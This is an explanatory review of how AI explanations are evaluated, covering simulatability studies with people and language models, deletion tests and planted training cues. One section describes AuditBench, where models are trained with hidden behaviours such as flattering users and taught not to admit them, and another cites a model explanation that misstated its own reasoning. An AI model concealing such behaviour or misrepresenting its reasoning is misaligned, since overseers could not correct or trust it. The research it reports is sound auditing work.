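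## Asking people to predict or change the model's output

Researchers can also deliberately measure agreement with the model. They ask people to predict the model's output for a review, or to edit the review to change that output, and score them against the model's actual output. If people do better after seeing explanations than people who saw none, they learned something about the model from the explanations.

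Simulatability is how well a person can predict a model's output. In forward simulation, the person sees a new input and predicts the output. In counterfactual simulation, the person sees an input with its output and predicts the model's output for an altered version of that input.

### Why it helps if people can't do the task

Someone who can do a task can predict an accurate model without understanding it. Suppose a reader judges whether film reviews are positive correctly 95 per cent of the time, and a classifier does so 90 per cent of the time. If they make their mistakes independently, the reader's own answers will match the classifier's

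0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 86 per cent of the time.

This leaves little room for an explanation to make a difference. For a reader who judges 55 per cent of hotel reviews correctly and a classifier that judges 88 per cent correctly, the same formula gives 54 per cent. Such a reader has to learn something about the classifier to predict its output much better than by guessing.

Readers who distrust gushing praise might assume that the classifier does too. This would affect their predictions, but about equally with and without explanations.

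When a task is easy, researchers can choose test items so that knowing the right answer doesn't help people predict the model's output. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) ensured that the model was wrong on half of the items in their forward test, so someone who always gave the true label would score 50 per cent. But such a test contains far more of the model's mistakes than people would normally see. Researchers can also use a task with no everyday meaning. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), participants predict whether an AI will put a graph in "Class A" or "Class B". The researchers also control how accurate the explanations are, using highlights that overlap the decisive part of the graph by 100, 85, 70 or 55 per cent.

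### Early tests with film reviews and incomes

Hase and Bansal tested 32 undergraduates, all of whom had taken a course in computer science or statistics, using two neural networks. One labelled sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and the other predicted from personal details whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year.

In the forward test, students studied 16 examples with the model's outputs and then predicted its outputs for new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the outputs for the same new inputs again. The explanations never covered the test inputs, so they couldn't reveal the answers the way the coloured highlights did in the hotel review tutorials. In the counterfactual test, students predicted the outputs for altered inputs before and after seeing explanations for the original inputs.

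The students saw one of five kinds of explanation, including LIME and a method that cites a similar known example. On the film reviews, changes in accuracy ranged from −1.9 to +3.8 percentage points, and none was statistically significant. LIME raised accuracy by 11.3 points on the income data (*p* = 0.014), and similar examples raised it by 9.5 points in the counterfactual test (*p* = 0.032). These two results are weak evidence that either method works, because Hase and Bansal made 20 such comparisons and about one would be significant by chance alone. The evidence that the other methods don't work is also weak, because the margins of error were between 8 and 13 points.

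In one of their examples, the model classified a sentence about "a bittersweet film" as positive, and a rule-based explanation attributed this to the word "bittersweet". The altered sentence had "teary" instead, along with other changes. The rule applied only to sentences containing "bittersweet", so it didn't help students predict the model's output for the altered one.

Students also rated on a seven-point scale how well each explanation showed why the model "thought what it did". The ratings didn't predict whether students would correctly predict the model's output on the altered input. For film reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points. The ratings were therefore a poor guide to how useful an explanation was, even on a task the students could do easily.

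### Guessing and editing with a fake review detector

Some of Hase and Bansal's students said they had trouble remembering during the test what they had learned from the examples. Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021), in *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, tried to avoid this problem by putting one test review after every two training reviews. They used the Ott collection because it is hard for people but not for classifiers. Their linear classifier labelled 87.8 per cent of the reviews correctly, and BERT labelled 89.8 per cent.

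Participants first guessed whether the model would classify a review as genuine or fake. They then had three minutes to edit the review so that the model became less confident in its original answer, or changed it. After each edit, the screen showed the model's updated answer and confidence. During the participants' training, it also highlighted the words that influenced the model's answer, and these highlights changed with the edits. The test reviews had no highlights.

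Participants could not change the experience that the review described. For example, they could change "My husband and I" to "We", but they could not add that the staff were unfriendly. The researchers discarded heavily rewritten reviews and checked the rest by hand.

The experiment had 173 participants from Mechanical Turk, in seven groups of about 25. Each participant worked through 20 training reviews and 10 test reviews in about 90 minutes, for $20 plus a bonus of 10 cents per correct guess and 20 cents per changed prediction. Two groups, one for each model, saw no explanations. The other linear-model group saw the model's word weights. Two BERT groups saw highlights, one from LIME and the other from integrated gradients, which measures how sensitive the output is to each word as the input changes from a neutral starting point to the actual review.

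For the last two groups, Arora and colleagues explained BERT using a linear model trained to imitate it. To train this model, they collected about 13,700 more hotel reviews from TripAdvisor and recorded BERT's answer for each. The linear model matched BERT on 88.2 per cent of these reviews. Both groups saw highlights based on the linear model's word weights, and one group also saw a list of 40 cue words, the 20 with the largest weights for each class.

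| Model and explanation | Outputs guessed correctly | Confidence lost in training (points) | Confidence lost in test (points) | Predictions changed in test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, none | 53.1% | 8.0 | 5.9 | 15.0% |
| Linear, word weights | 54.5% | 21.3 | 8.9 | 16.0% |
| BERT, none | 57.1% | 10.7 | 9.2 | 12.4% |
| BERT, LIME | 56.4% | 10.2 | 6.1 | 7.7% |
| BERT, integrated gradients | 56.6% | 16.5 | 10.4 | 13.6% |
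| BERT, imitation's weights | 60.5% | 22.6 | 14.9 | 21.3% |
| BERT, imitation's weights and cue list | 55.7% | 29.9 | 23.6 | 31.6% |

None of the explanations clearly improved participants' guesses. This is a stronger negative result than Hase and Bansal's, because participants made an average of 7.5 edits per review and so saw how the model responded to about 225 texts. But the guessing scores cover all 30 reviews, including the first few, when participants had seen hardly any explanations. This would make any effect of learning look smaller.

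The editing results differ more between groups. Participants who could see the linear model's weights lowered its confidence much further than those without explanations. Most of this advantage disappeared in the test, where the estimated difference was 2.9 points. Arora and colleagues call this difference statistically significant, but their 95 per cent interval runs from −0.2 to 6.0, so the evidence is borderline. LIME didn't help with BERT in either phase, and integrated gradients helped only while the highlights were visible.

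The cue list had the clearest effect. It added an estimated 14.3 points (95 per cent interval 8.7 to 19.9) to the confidence lost in the test and 18.7 points to the share of predictions changed. The imitation's highlights alone added an estimated 5.0 points to the confidence lost (interval −0.7 to 10.7).

The groups without explanations had the same live display of the model's confidence, and they changed 12 to 15 per cent of the test predictions by trial and error. Any advantage over those groups therefore has to come from the explanations or from chance.

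### Why editing was easier than guessing

Predicting the model's output requires weighing all the evidence in a review, while editing the review to change the output takes only one or two reliable facts about the model. For the invented review from the first section, "My husband loved Chicago. Small bathroom, great location", a reader has to combine six weights and a constant to predict the output. These add up to +0.8, which gives a 69 per cent probability of deception. But a reader who remembers only that "my" and "husband" count towards "deceptive" can change "My husband" to "We". If "we" has no weight, the total falls by 1.2 to −0.4, the probability falls to about 40 per cent, and the model classifies the review as genuine.

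People who saw the linear model's weights guessed its output correctly only 54.5 per cent of the time, even though the weights are a completely faithful explanation. A faithful explanation can contain more than a person can remember and add up, so poor predictions aren't evidence that it is wrong.

The weights also stay the same from one review to the next, whereas LIME may give the same word different scores in different reviews. That may be why people learned nothing lasting from LIME's highlights, but it doesn't explain why the highlights didn't help even while they were visible. LIME may not have highlighted the words that affected BERT most. Participants did use the highlights. In the LIME group, 67 per cent of the first words that people replaced were among the most strongly highlighted fifth, more than in any other group. But edits to those words lowered BERT's confidence less than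 edits to the words highlighted by integrated gradients or the imitation.

The imitation only approximates BERT, but it gives each word a single weight that applies in every review. Listing the words with the largest weights gives people something they can remember, and about one in five edits used a cue word in both phases. No group saw a list made in any other way, so it is unclear whether the benefit came from the imitation or the list. Combining LIME's scores from many reviews into a list of 40 words might have worked too.

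People who can edit a review to change the model's output understand something about the model, but not necessarily about deception. Changing "My husband" to "We" doesn't make a fake review genuine, and a spammer could use the same list of cues to get past the detector. Arora and colleagues didn't test whether participants became better at recognising fake reviews themselves.

### Predicting answers to altered questions

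Researchers test a language model's written explanation of an answer by asking what it implies about the model's answers to other questions. In an example from *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025), a model says that dolphins swim because all aquatic animals swim. A reader would then expect it to say that starfish swim too. If it says they don't, the explanation has misled the reader about the model, even though the answer about dolphins was correct.

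*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) proposed two measures for this kind of test. Precision is how often the reader's predictions match what the model does. Generality is how widely the explanation applies beyond the original question. The two can conflict, because a vague explanation that applies to many questions may lead to wrong predictions.

A model's explanations of its own answers seem to give people little help in predicting its other answers. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026), 28 volunteers predicted GPT-4's answers to altered yes-or-no questions, first without and then with its explanation of the original answer. Accuracy rose from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent, which could easily be due to chance with 700 predictions in each round, while average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. With explanations, accuracy ranged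 from 40 to 84 per cent depending on how the researchers had altered the question, so the choice of alterations can affect accuracy far more than the explanation does.

Participants' comments show why they became more confident without becoming much more accurate. Some applied a criterion from the explanation to the new question, which gave the right prediction if GPT-4 used it too. Others relied on a convincing detail that had no influence on GPT-4's next answer. After reading an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, one participant concluded that GPT-4 would judge police work dangerous.

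People can also answer many of these questions themselves, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. Hong and Roth told participants to predict the model's answer instead of giving their own opinion, but it is hard to stop people from using what they know. Questions that participants couldn't answer would show more clearly what the explanations contribute.

### Language models in place of human predictors

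Most recent experiments use language models as predictors, because they can make thousands of predictions cheaply. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) evaluated explanations from 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models answered questions such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee will soon resign. Five other language models then predicted each model's answer for a similar real case that differed in one or two details.

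Mayne and colleagues measured how much of the possible improvement an explanation delivered:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If explanations raise accuracy from 70 to 80 per cent, the gain is 0.10/0.30, or one third. The 18 models' explanations gave gains of 11 to 37 per cent, equivalent to 4 to 11 percentage points of accuracy.

Mayne and colleagues tested whether the explanations contained information available only to the model itself by replacing them with explanations from other models that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations produced a larger gain in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. This is some evidence of self-knowledge, but a model with no access to the original model's workings could still provide about nine tenths of the benefit. Much of the benefit may therefore come from the models reasoning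 in similar ways.

Prediction tests can also show that an explanation is misleading when people would probably rate it highly. GPT-5.2 was asked to choose between letting a car continue, which would kill four men, and making it swerve, which would kill four women. It chose to continue, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women were swapped, it chose to swerve despite this principle. Across the models, all five predictors got the altered case wrong for between 5 and 15 per cent of explanations, which the researchers call highly misleading.

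A language model isn't a good substitute for a person in these tests. When Hong and Roth had language models answer their questions, explanations raised a weaker model's accuracy by about 30 percentage points and a stronger one's by about 15, compared with two points for people. Language-model predictions matched the human ones only about 60 per cent of the time. In a second comparison, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) found that the benefit of written reasons and of feature attributions expressed as sentences varied with the model and the format.

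Like people, language models can solve the task themselves instead of using the explanation. *ConSim* (2025) introduced a procedure in which a language model is given examples of another model's outputs, with or without explanations, and then predicts that model's outputs for new texts. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, repeated this with more kinds of explanation and found that the explanations changed the predictions only slightly. On several datasets, predictors that were given no examples or explanations still scored above 70 per cent.

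That score is surprising because the explained model was wrong on half of the test items, so always giving the true label would have scored 50 per cent. To reach 70 per cent, the predictor had to repeat at least 40 per cent of the model's mistakes. Hase and Bansal's way of balancing the items therefore doesn't fully solve the problem when the predictor and the model tend to misclassify the same texts.

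Hiding the class names creates a different problem. If the predictor has to choose between "Class 0" and "Class 1", an explanation can score well just by revealing that Class 0 means "surgeon". Poché and colleagues tested an explanation that only named the predicted class, and it beat all the real methods.

Explanations helped most when the task was hard, such as telling anger from annoyance, and Poché and colleagues recommend using new or difficult tasks. They used small models as predictors and had them answer without reasoning first, so larger models may behave differently. Judging hotel reviews would be a suitably difficult task, since the language models that Liu and colleagues tested did poorly at it without rules. But the Ott collection of hotel reviews has been public since 2011, so a newer model may have seen its reviews and labels during training.

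Researchers can also pick questions on which the predictor's own answer differs from the model's, as Hase and Potts (2026) did in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*. They trained models to write reasoning that helps a predictor. This raised the predictor's score by 35 points when the only change to a question was removing a known hint, such as a professor's supposed opinion. The score rose by only 2 points when the changes were more varied. Good results on one simple kind of change may therefore not predict results on other kinds.

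*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) studied model behaviour that nobody had planted. The predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, saw a conversation and a proposed change, and had to estimate whether the change would affect the behaviour. In one case, a model misread a short program and gave the wrong range for a random number in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the variables "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake in only 1 of 30.

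Karvonen and colleagues gave the predictor three tools that describe a model's internal activity in words. None of them improved its predictions for either of the two models tested, and the result was the same with GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as predictors. The tools' descriptions usually mentioned both the feature in question and the behaviour, but seldom linked them. When a change did affect the behaviour, one tool's descriptions stated the cause in only 0.6 per cent of cases.

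## Testing explanations without human judges

Every test so far needs a reader, either a person or a language model, who may bring in outside knowledge or misunderstand a correct explanation. Researchers can avoid this by comparing the explanation directly with the model's behaviour. They can delete the highlighted words and see whether the output changes, or train the model to rely on a cue they choose and see whether the explanation reveals it. They can also calculate how much an ideal reader could learn from an explanation and compare that with what real people gain.

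### Deleting the highlighted words

Deleting a word that a model relies on should change the model's output. In a removal test, a researcher deletes the words that the explanation highlights and measures how much the output changes. In a sufficiency test, the researcher keeps only the highlighted words and again measures the change from the original output. An explanation does well if the output changes a lot in the first test and little in the second.

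The linear classifier from the first section gave the invented review "My husband loved Chicago. Small bathroom, great location" a total of +0.8, or a 69 per cent probability of being deceptive. Suppose one explanation highlights "Chicago" and "my", which have the largest weights towards "deceptive", and another highlights "loved" and "great", which have no weight.

| Highlighted words | Probability of "deceptive" without them | Probability of "deceptive" with only them |
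|---|---|---|
| Chicago, my | 25% | 86% |
| loved, great | 69% | 48% |

Deleting "Chicago" and "my" lowers the total by 1.9, so the classifier now labels the review genuine. Deleting "loved" and "great" does not change the total, so the second explanation is false, even if readers find it convincing. As a control, the researcher should also delete two words at random, which would lower this total by about 0.2 on average.

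With a linear classifier, the test only repeats what the weights already show. It is more informative when words affect one another, as in Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni's example of "nothing better than hot sausages". "Better" adds 1.2 to the total, but deleting it also removes the 0.9 subtracted when "nothing" comes before a positive word, so the total falls only from +0.3 to 0. Deleting "hot sausages", which adds 0.5, lowers the total to −0.2 and makes the output negative. "Hot sausages" therefore matters more to this prediction than "better", despite its smaller weight.

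Deleting one word at a time can miss evidence that a text contains twice. If a model labels every review containing "my" or "husband" as deceptive, deleting only one of these words from a review with both does not change the label.

### How many patterns settle a prediction

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni used a sufficiency test to decide how many patterns an AXPLR explanation should show. For each text, they kept the constant and all the patterns that opposed the prediction, then looked for the smallest number of supporting patterns that would still produce that prediction. In the invented review, the constant and the opposing words add up to −1.6. "Chicago" contributes only 1.2, but "Chicago" and "my" together contribute 1.9, so two supporting patterns are needed.

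Three to four supporting patterns were enough for 80 per cent of the 320 hotel reviews in the test set, although the average review matched about 19 patterns for and against. Clothing reviews needed one to three. Phone messages predicted to be "spam" needed four to six, while those predicted to be "not spam" often needed none because the constant already favoured that label.

A short explanation can therefore be enough to determine most predictions, but its patterns aren't necessarily good evidence of deception. The classifier was wrong about 47 of the 320 hotel reviews, and the test doesn't distinguish patterns that determine a wrong prediction from those that determine a correct one. The calculation also includes every opposing pattern, but a reader who sees only three or four supporting patterns can't tell how strong the opposing ones were. Researchers would still need to test such a short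 list with people to find out whether it helps them.

### The problem of unnatural text

The main objection to removal tests is that deleting words can produce text unlike anything in the model's training data. Without "better", the restaurant review reads "There is nothing than hot sausages of this restaurant". A neural network's output might change because the sentence is now ungrammatical rather than because the missing word was evidence. An explanation could then score well by highlighting words that are needed for grammar.

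This doesn't affect classifiers that ignore word order, because for them a shorter review is just a shorter list of words. It also doesn't affect Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni's test, which adds up pattern scores without editing any text. For other models, researchers have three main replies.

One remedy is to replace words with a neutral placeholder instead of deleting them. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) compared several options for LIME, which has the same problem because it also removes words. On average, placeholders gave more accurate explanations than deletion. For BERT, the unknown-word placeholder usually worked better than the masked-word one, perhaps because BERT had seen only the unknown-word placeholder while training for the task. Placeholders therefore reduce the problem but don't eliminate it, because the choice of placeholder can affect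 the result.

Another reply is to retrain the model on texts with the highlighted words removed, so that such texts are no longer unfamiliar. If the new model is much less accurate, the words carried useful information. But this tests the new model, which may have learned to use different evidence. A hotel review classifier retrained without "Chicago" might rely more on "my".

Researchers can also rewrite the text naturally instead of deleting words. Karvonen and colleagues did this with prompts to language models. One model turned a light comedy into a story of psychological decline when the prompt contained the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted", but kept it a comedy when the phrase was "I love being accepted". Karvonen and colleagues ran each version 30 times and counted an edit as effective only if it changed how often the behaviour occurred by at least 50 percentage points. Natural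 edits take more work, since someone has to think of them and check that they don't change several things at once. They had language models do most of this, at a cost of one to two dollars per behaviour.

### Planting a cue in the training data

Explanation methods can disagree even about a single word. Bastings and colleagues ran four common methods on a sentence from a film review. One gave the word "eastwood" the highest score in the sentence, and two gave it the lowest. A developer couldn't tell from these scores whether the model relied on actors' names.

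Bastings and colleagues therefore trained models to rely on cues that they had chosen themselves:

1. They invented cue words that didn't occur in the data, such as "#0" and "#1".
2. They copied some of the real texts, inserted a cue word at a random position and set the label according to the cue, whatever the text said. This made the training data 20 per cent larger.
3. They trained one model on the enlarged data and another of the same type on the original data.
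4. They tested both on texts that all contained a cue. The first model labelled at least 99.7 per cent correctly and the second 50 per cent, so the first must have been using the cue.
5. They had each explanation method rank the words in these texts, and measured what share of the cue words came top.

They also tried two kinds of cue made of two words. In one, "#0" or "#1" determined the label only if another invented word was present. In the other, the order of "#0" and "#1" determined the label. To keep the model from treating texts with strange words as a separate category, they put single cue words into some ordinary texts without changing the labels. The invented cues resemble ones that models learn by accident. For example, earlier researchers had found that BERT largely ignored the text of a film review if it contained a rating such as "3 out of 10".

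The experiment covered short film-review sentences, full film reviews and Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity. It used BERT and the LSTM, an older type of neural network. This table gives the share of cue words that each method ranked at the top, as a range where results differed between datasets:

| Method | BERT, one-word cue | BERT, two-word cues | LSTM, one-word cue | LSTM, two-word cues |
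|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the gradient | 99% | 87–100% | 37–100% | 50–56% |
| Gradient times input | 29–59% | 31–58% | 100% | 35–92% |
| Integrated gradients | 69–99% | 47–71% | 100% | 71–87% |
| LIME | 98–100% | 59–88% | 100% | 66–85% |

The gradient measures how strongly the output responds to small changes in the numbers that represent a word. Its overall size identified the cues almost perfectly in BERT but poorly in the LSTM. When Bastings and colleagues averaged the gradient's components instead, the share for BERT fell to between 34 and 46 per cent. They trained each model only once, so small differences between methods may be due to chance, but many of the differences are too large for that.

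Gradient times input always found the one-word cue in the LSTM, but found as little as 35 per cent of the slightly harder two-word cues. A researcher who tested only the easiest cue could choose a method that fails on more realistic ones.

The best method for BERT may also be hard for people to use. The size of a gradient is never negative, so it shows that a word mattered but not which label it supported. The single-colour highlights that hardly helped Lai and colleagues' participants had the same limitation. The test also doesn't measure whether people would recognise a problem. A developer who sees "#0" highlighted will know that something is wrong, but one who sees "Chicago" still has to work out whether it is a quirk of the data or real evidence.

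### Language models with hidden behaviour

Researchers now plant whole behaviours in language models. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) created 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or opposing AI regulation. Half the models learned their behaviour from conversations that demonstrated it, and half from invented documents that described it. The team then trained every model not to admit its behaviour, some with a milder method and others with a stricter one.

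The investigator was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the target model and, in most conditions, use one additional tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and a third language model checked whether any of them described the hidden behaviour.

With chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5 per cent of its attempts. The most useful tool raised this to 58.0 per cent by having a separate language model write many different passages for the target to continue. This tool did not use the target's internals.

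Tools that read or altered the target's internal activity were less useful. On models trained from documents and given the milder training against confessing, they raised average success from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. On models trained from conversations, they made almost no difference. Sparse autoencoders, which break internal activity into features people can interpret, gave little benefit on any kind of model.

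Some tools produced good evidence that the investigator failed to use. Sheshadri and colleagues attribute this to the investigator using the tool too rarely, being unable to distinguish useful output from noise, or not turning the evidence into a correct guess. Replacing human judges with a language model therefore doesn't remove the reader's influence on the result, so researchers still need to check separately what the tool's output contains.

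### From planted cues to natural ones

Tools that work on planted behaviour may not work on behaviour that arises on its own. The three tools that didn't help Karvonen and colleagues' predictor were all types that had helped investigators find planted behaviours.

Karvonen and colleagues suggest that planted behaviours are easier to detect because the training that creates them leaves conspicuous traces. In one experiment, researchers had trained a model to keep a word secret. An investigator could find the word by checking which concepts were active just before the model answered and picking one that didn't appear in the conversation. When a behaviour arises naturally, its cause is usually already in the prompt, like the variable names "max" and "min" in the coding mistake described earlier. We would expect to find it in the model's activity anyway, so a tool would have to show that it caused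 the behaviour, which these tools seldom did.

The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the tasks differed. Investigators of planted behaviour had to find out what a model was hiding, whereas Karvonen and colleagues' predictor had to judge whether a particular edit would change an answer. Some edits may have effects that can't be predicted without trying them, so the highest achievable score is unknown. But lack of effort doesn't explain the failure, since Karvonen and colleagues even had Claude Fable 5 spend a night trying to improve the prompts and settings for each tool, without success.

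In AuditBench, tools that helped with models trained on documents often failed with models trained on conversations, even though both groups had the same 14 behaviours. If the results depend this much on how researchers train a behaviour into a model, they are an unreliable guide to behaviour that researchers did not train in deliberately.

Fake review detectors have a similar problem. Bastings and colleagues' cues always determined the label, whereas "Chicago" and "my" only make it more likely that a review is fake. The classifier also combines them with many other words. A more realistic test would plant a weak cue, for example by adding an invented word to 60 per cent of the fake reviews and 40 per cent of the genuine ones. An explanation method that found this cue would be more likely to find natural cues too.

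### What an ideal user could gain

Removal tests and planted cues measure whether an explanation is faithful, but a faithful explanation may still contain nothing that helps a person decide. Experiments with people measure the benefit, but if there isn't one, they don't show why. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, address this by calculating the most that anyone could gain. They first describe the task as a decision problem, which for hotel reviews has four parts:

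- The state is whether the review is genuine or deceptive.
- The action is to flag the review or leave it alone.
- The utility is 1 for flagging a deceptive review or leaving a genuine one, and 0 for a mistake, so average utility is the same as accuracy.
- The signal is whatever the user sees before deciding, such as the review, the model's prediction, the explanation or a combination of these.

The ideal user knows how often each signal occurs with each state, and always chooses the action with the highest expected utility. The average result is

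*R*(*V*) = Σᵥ *p*(*v*) maxₐ Σₛ *p*(*s* | *v*) *u*(*a*, *s*),

where *v* is a possible value of the signal *V*, *s* the state, *a* the action and *u* the utility. The value of the signal is *R*(*V*) minus the best result possible without it.

Suppose an explanation only shows whether "Chicago" is highlighted. In this invented example, half of all reviews are deceptive, and 40 per cent have the highlight. Deceptive reviews make up 75 per cent of those with the highlight and 33 per cent of those without it. The ideal user flags the reviews with the highlight as deceptive, accepts the rest as genuine, and is right 0.4 × 75 + 0.6 × 67 = 70 per cent of the time. Guessing would give 50 per cent, so the explanation raises the ideal user's accuracy by 20 percentage points.

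An explanation adds nothing for an ideal user who already has the whole review and the prediction, as Chen and colleagues also argue. Guo and colleagues conclude that anyone who offers explanations must assume that people don't fully use the information they have. They therefore treat the ideal user's accuracy with the whole review as an upper limit, and ask how much of the possible improvement the explanation provides by itself.

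They also calculate what the explanation could add to people's own judgement. They give the ideal user the answers that people gave without the explanation, then add the explanation and measure the improvement. If people already know the information in the explanation, the improvement will be close to zero.

### Applying the method to hotel reviews

Guo and colleagues applied this to Lai and Tan's data. They had to recreate the heatmaps, random heatmaps and pairs of similar reviews because the data didn't include them.

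Every review is different, so an ideal user who treated each text as a separate signal could memorise the labels. To prevent this, Guo and colleagues grouped similar reviews and similar explanations. They used part of the data to calculate the share of deceptive reviews in each group, and checked that the ideal user did almost as well on the rest.

Either the heatmap or the pair of similar reviews alone gave the ideal user 40 to 50 per cent of the improvement available from the whole text. The answers people gave after seeing the model's prediction but no explanation provided only about 20 per cent. Adding one of these explanations to those answers would provide 26 to 39 per cent of the remaining improvement, or roughly 10 to 15 percentage points of accuracy. The explanations therefore contained information that people weren't already using.

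These estimates may be too high. The rounded figures imply that an ideal user with the whole text would be nearly 100 per cent accurate, compared with 87 per cent for the classifier. The grouping may not have prevented all the memorising. The ideal user can also use anything that predicts the labels in the Ott collection, including clues to where a review came from.

Guo and colleagues compared these possible gains with how much more accurate people were with each explanation than with the prediction alone:

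| Explanation | Gain in accuracy (points) | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | 10 | 7–13 |
| Similar reviews | 8 | 4–11 |
| Random heatmap | 7 | 3–10 |

Random heatmaps helped nearly as much as real ones, mainly because even random highlights made people accept more of the classifier's predictions. So although the real heatmaps helped by about as much as the information in them would allow, we can't conclude that people understood most of that information.

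Stating the classifier's accuracy helped Lai and Tan's participants even more than showing them a heatmap did. The statement is the same for every review, so on its own it can't help even an ideal user tell which ones are fake. Guo and colleagues use such statements to argue that an explanation can be useful without letting people verify the prediction, contrary to Fok and Weld's theory.

### Missing information and unused information

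When an explanation doesn't help, comparing the ideal user's gain with people's gain can show why. If even an ideal user would gain little, the explanation lacks useful information, and presenting it differently won't help. If an ideal user would gain a lot but people don't, they are failing to use the information, and training or a clearer display might help.

Guo and colleagues found an example of missing information in an earlier experiment where people judged whether book and beer reviews were positive or negative. Most of the explanations added almost nothing to the information in people's own answers, and changes in accuracy ranged from −2 to +1 percentage points. The calculation needs only the answers people give without explanations, so the original researchers could have predicted this result from a small pilot study.

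Their example of unused information comes from a test with hidden training data. They trained one small language model on toxic comments and another on harmless ones, then explained each output by describing the model's most active sparse autoencoder features. Three features provided almost all the information an ideal user would need to tell which model had produced the output. The actual judge, the language model Qwen3-14B, became only 2 percentage points more accurate with three features and 4 points with five. People might have used the descriptions better, but Guo and colleagues didn't test them on people.

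The method still requires correct labels, so it can't be used on reviews whose authenticity nobody knows. Someone also has to choose the utility, and that choice can determine whether an explanation has any value. Suppose a travel site considers flagging an honest guest four times as bad as missing a fake. Flagging then makes sense only if the probability of deception is above 80 per cent. In the invented example, a highlight on "Chicago" raises it to 75 per cent, so the ideal user would never flag a review, and the explanation that added 20 percentage points of accuracy would have no value to this site. If the right utility is unclear, Guo and colleagues suggest calculating the value for many possible utilities and reporting the lowest.
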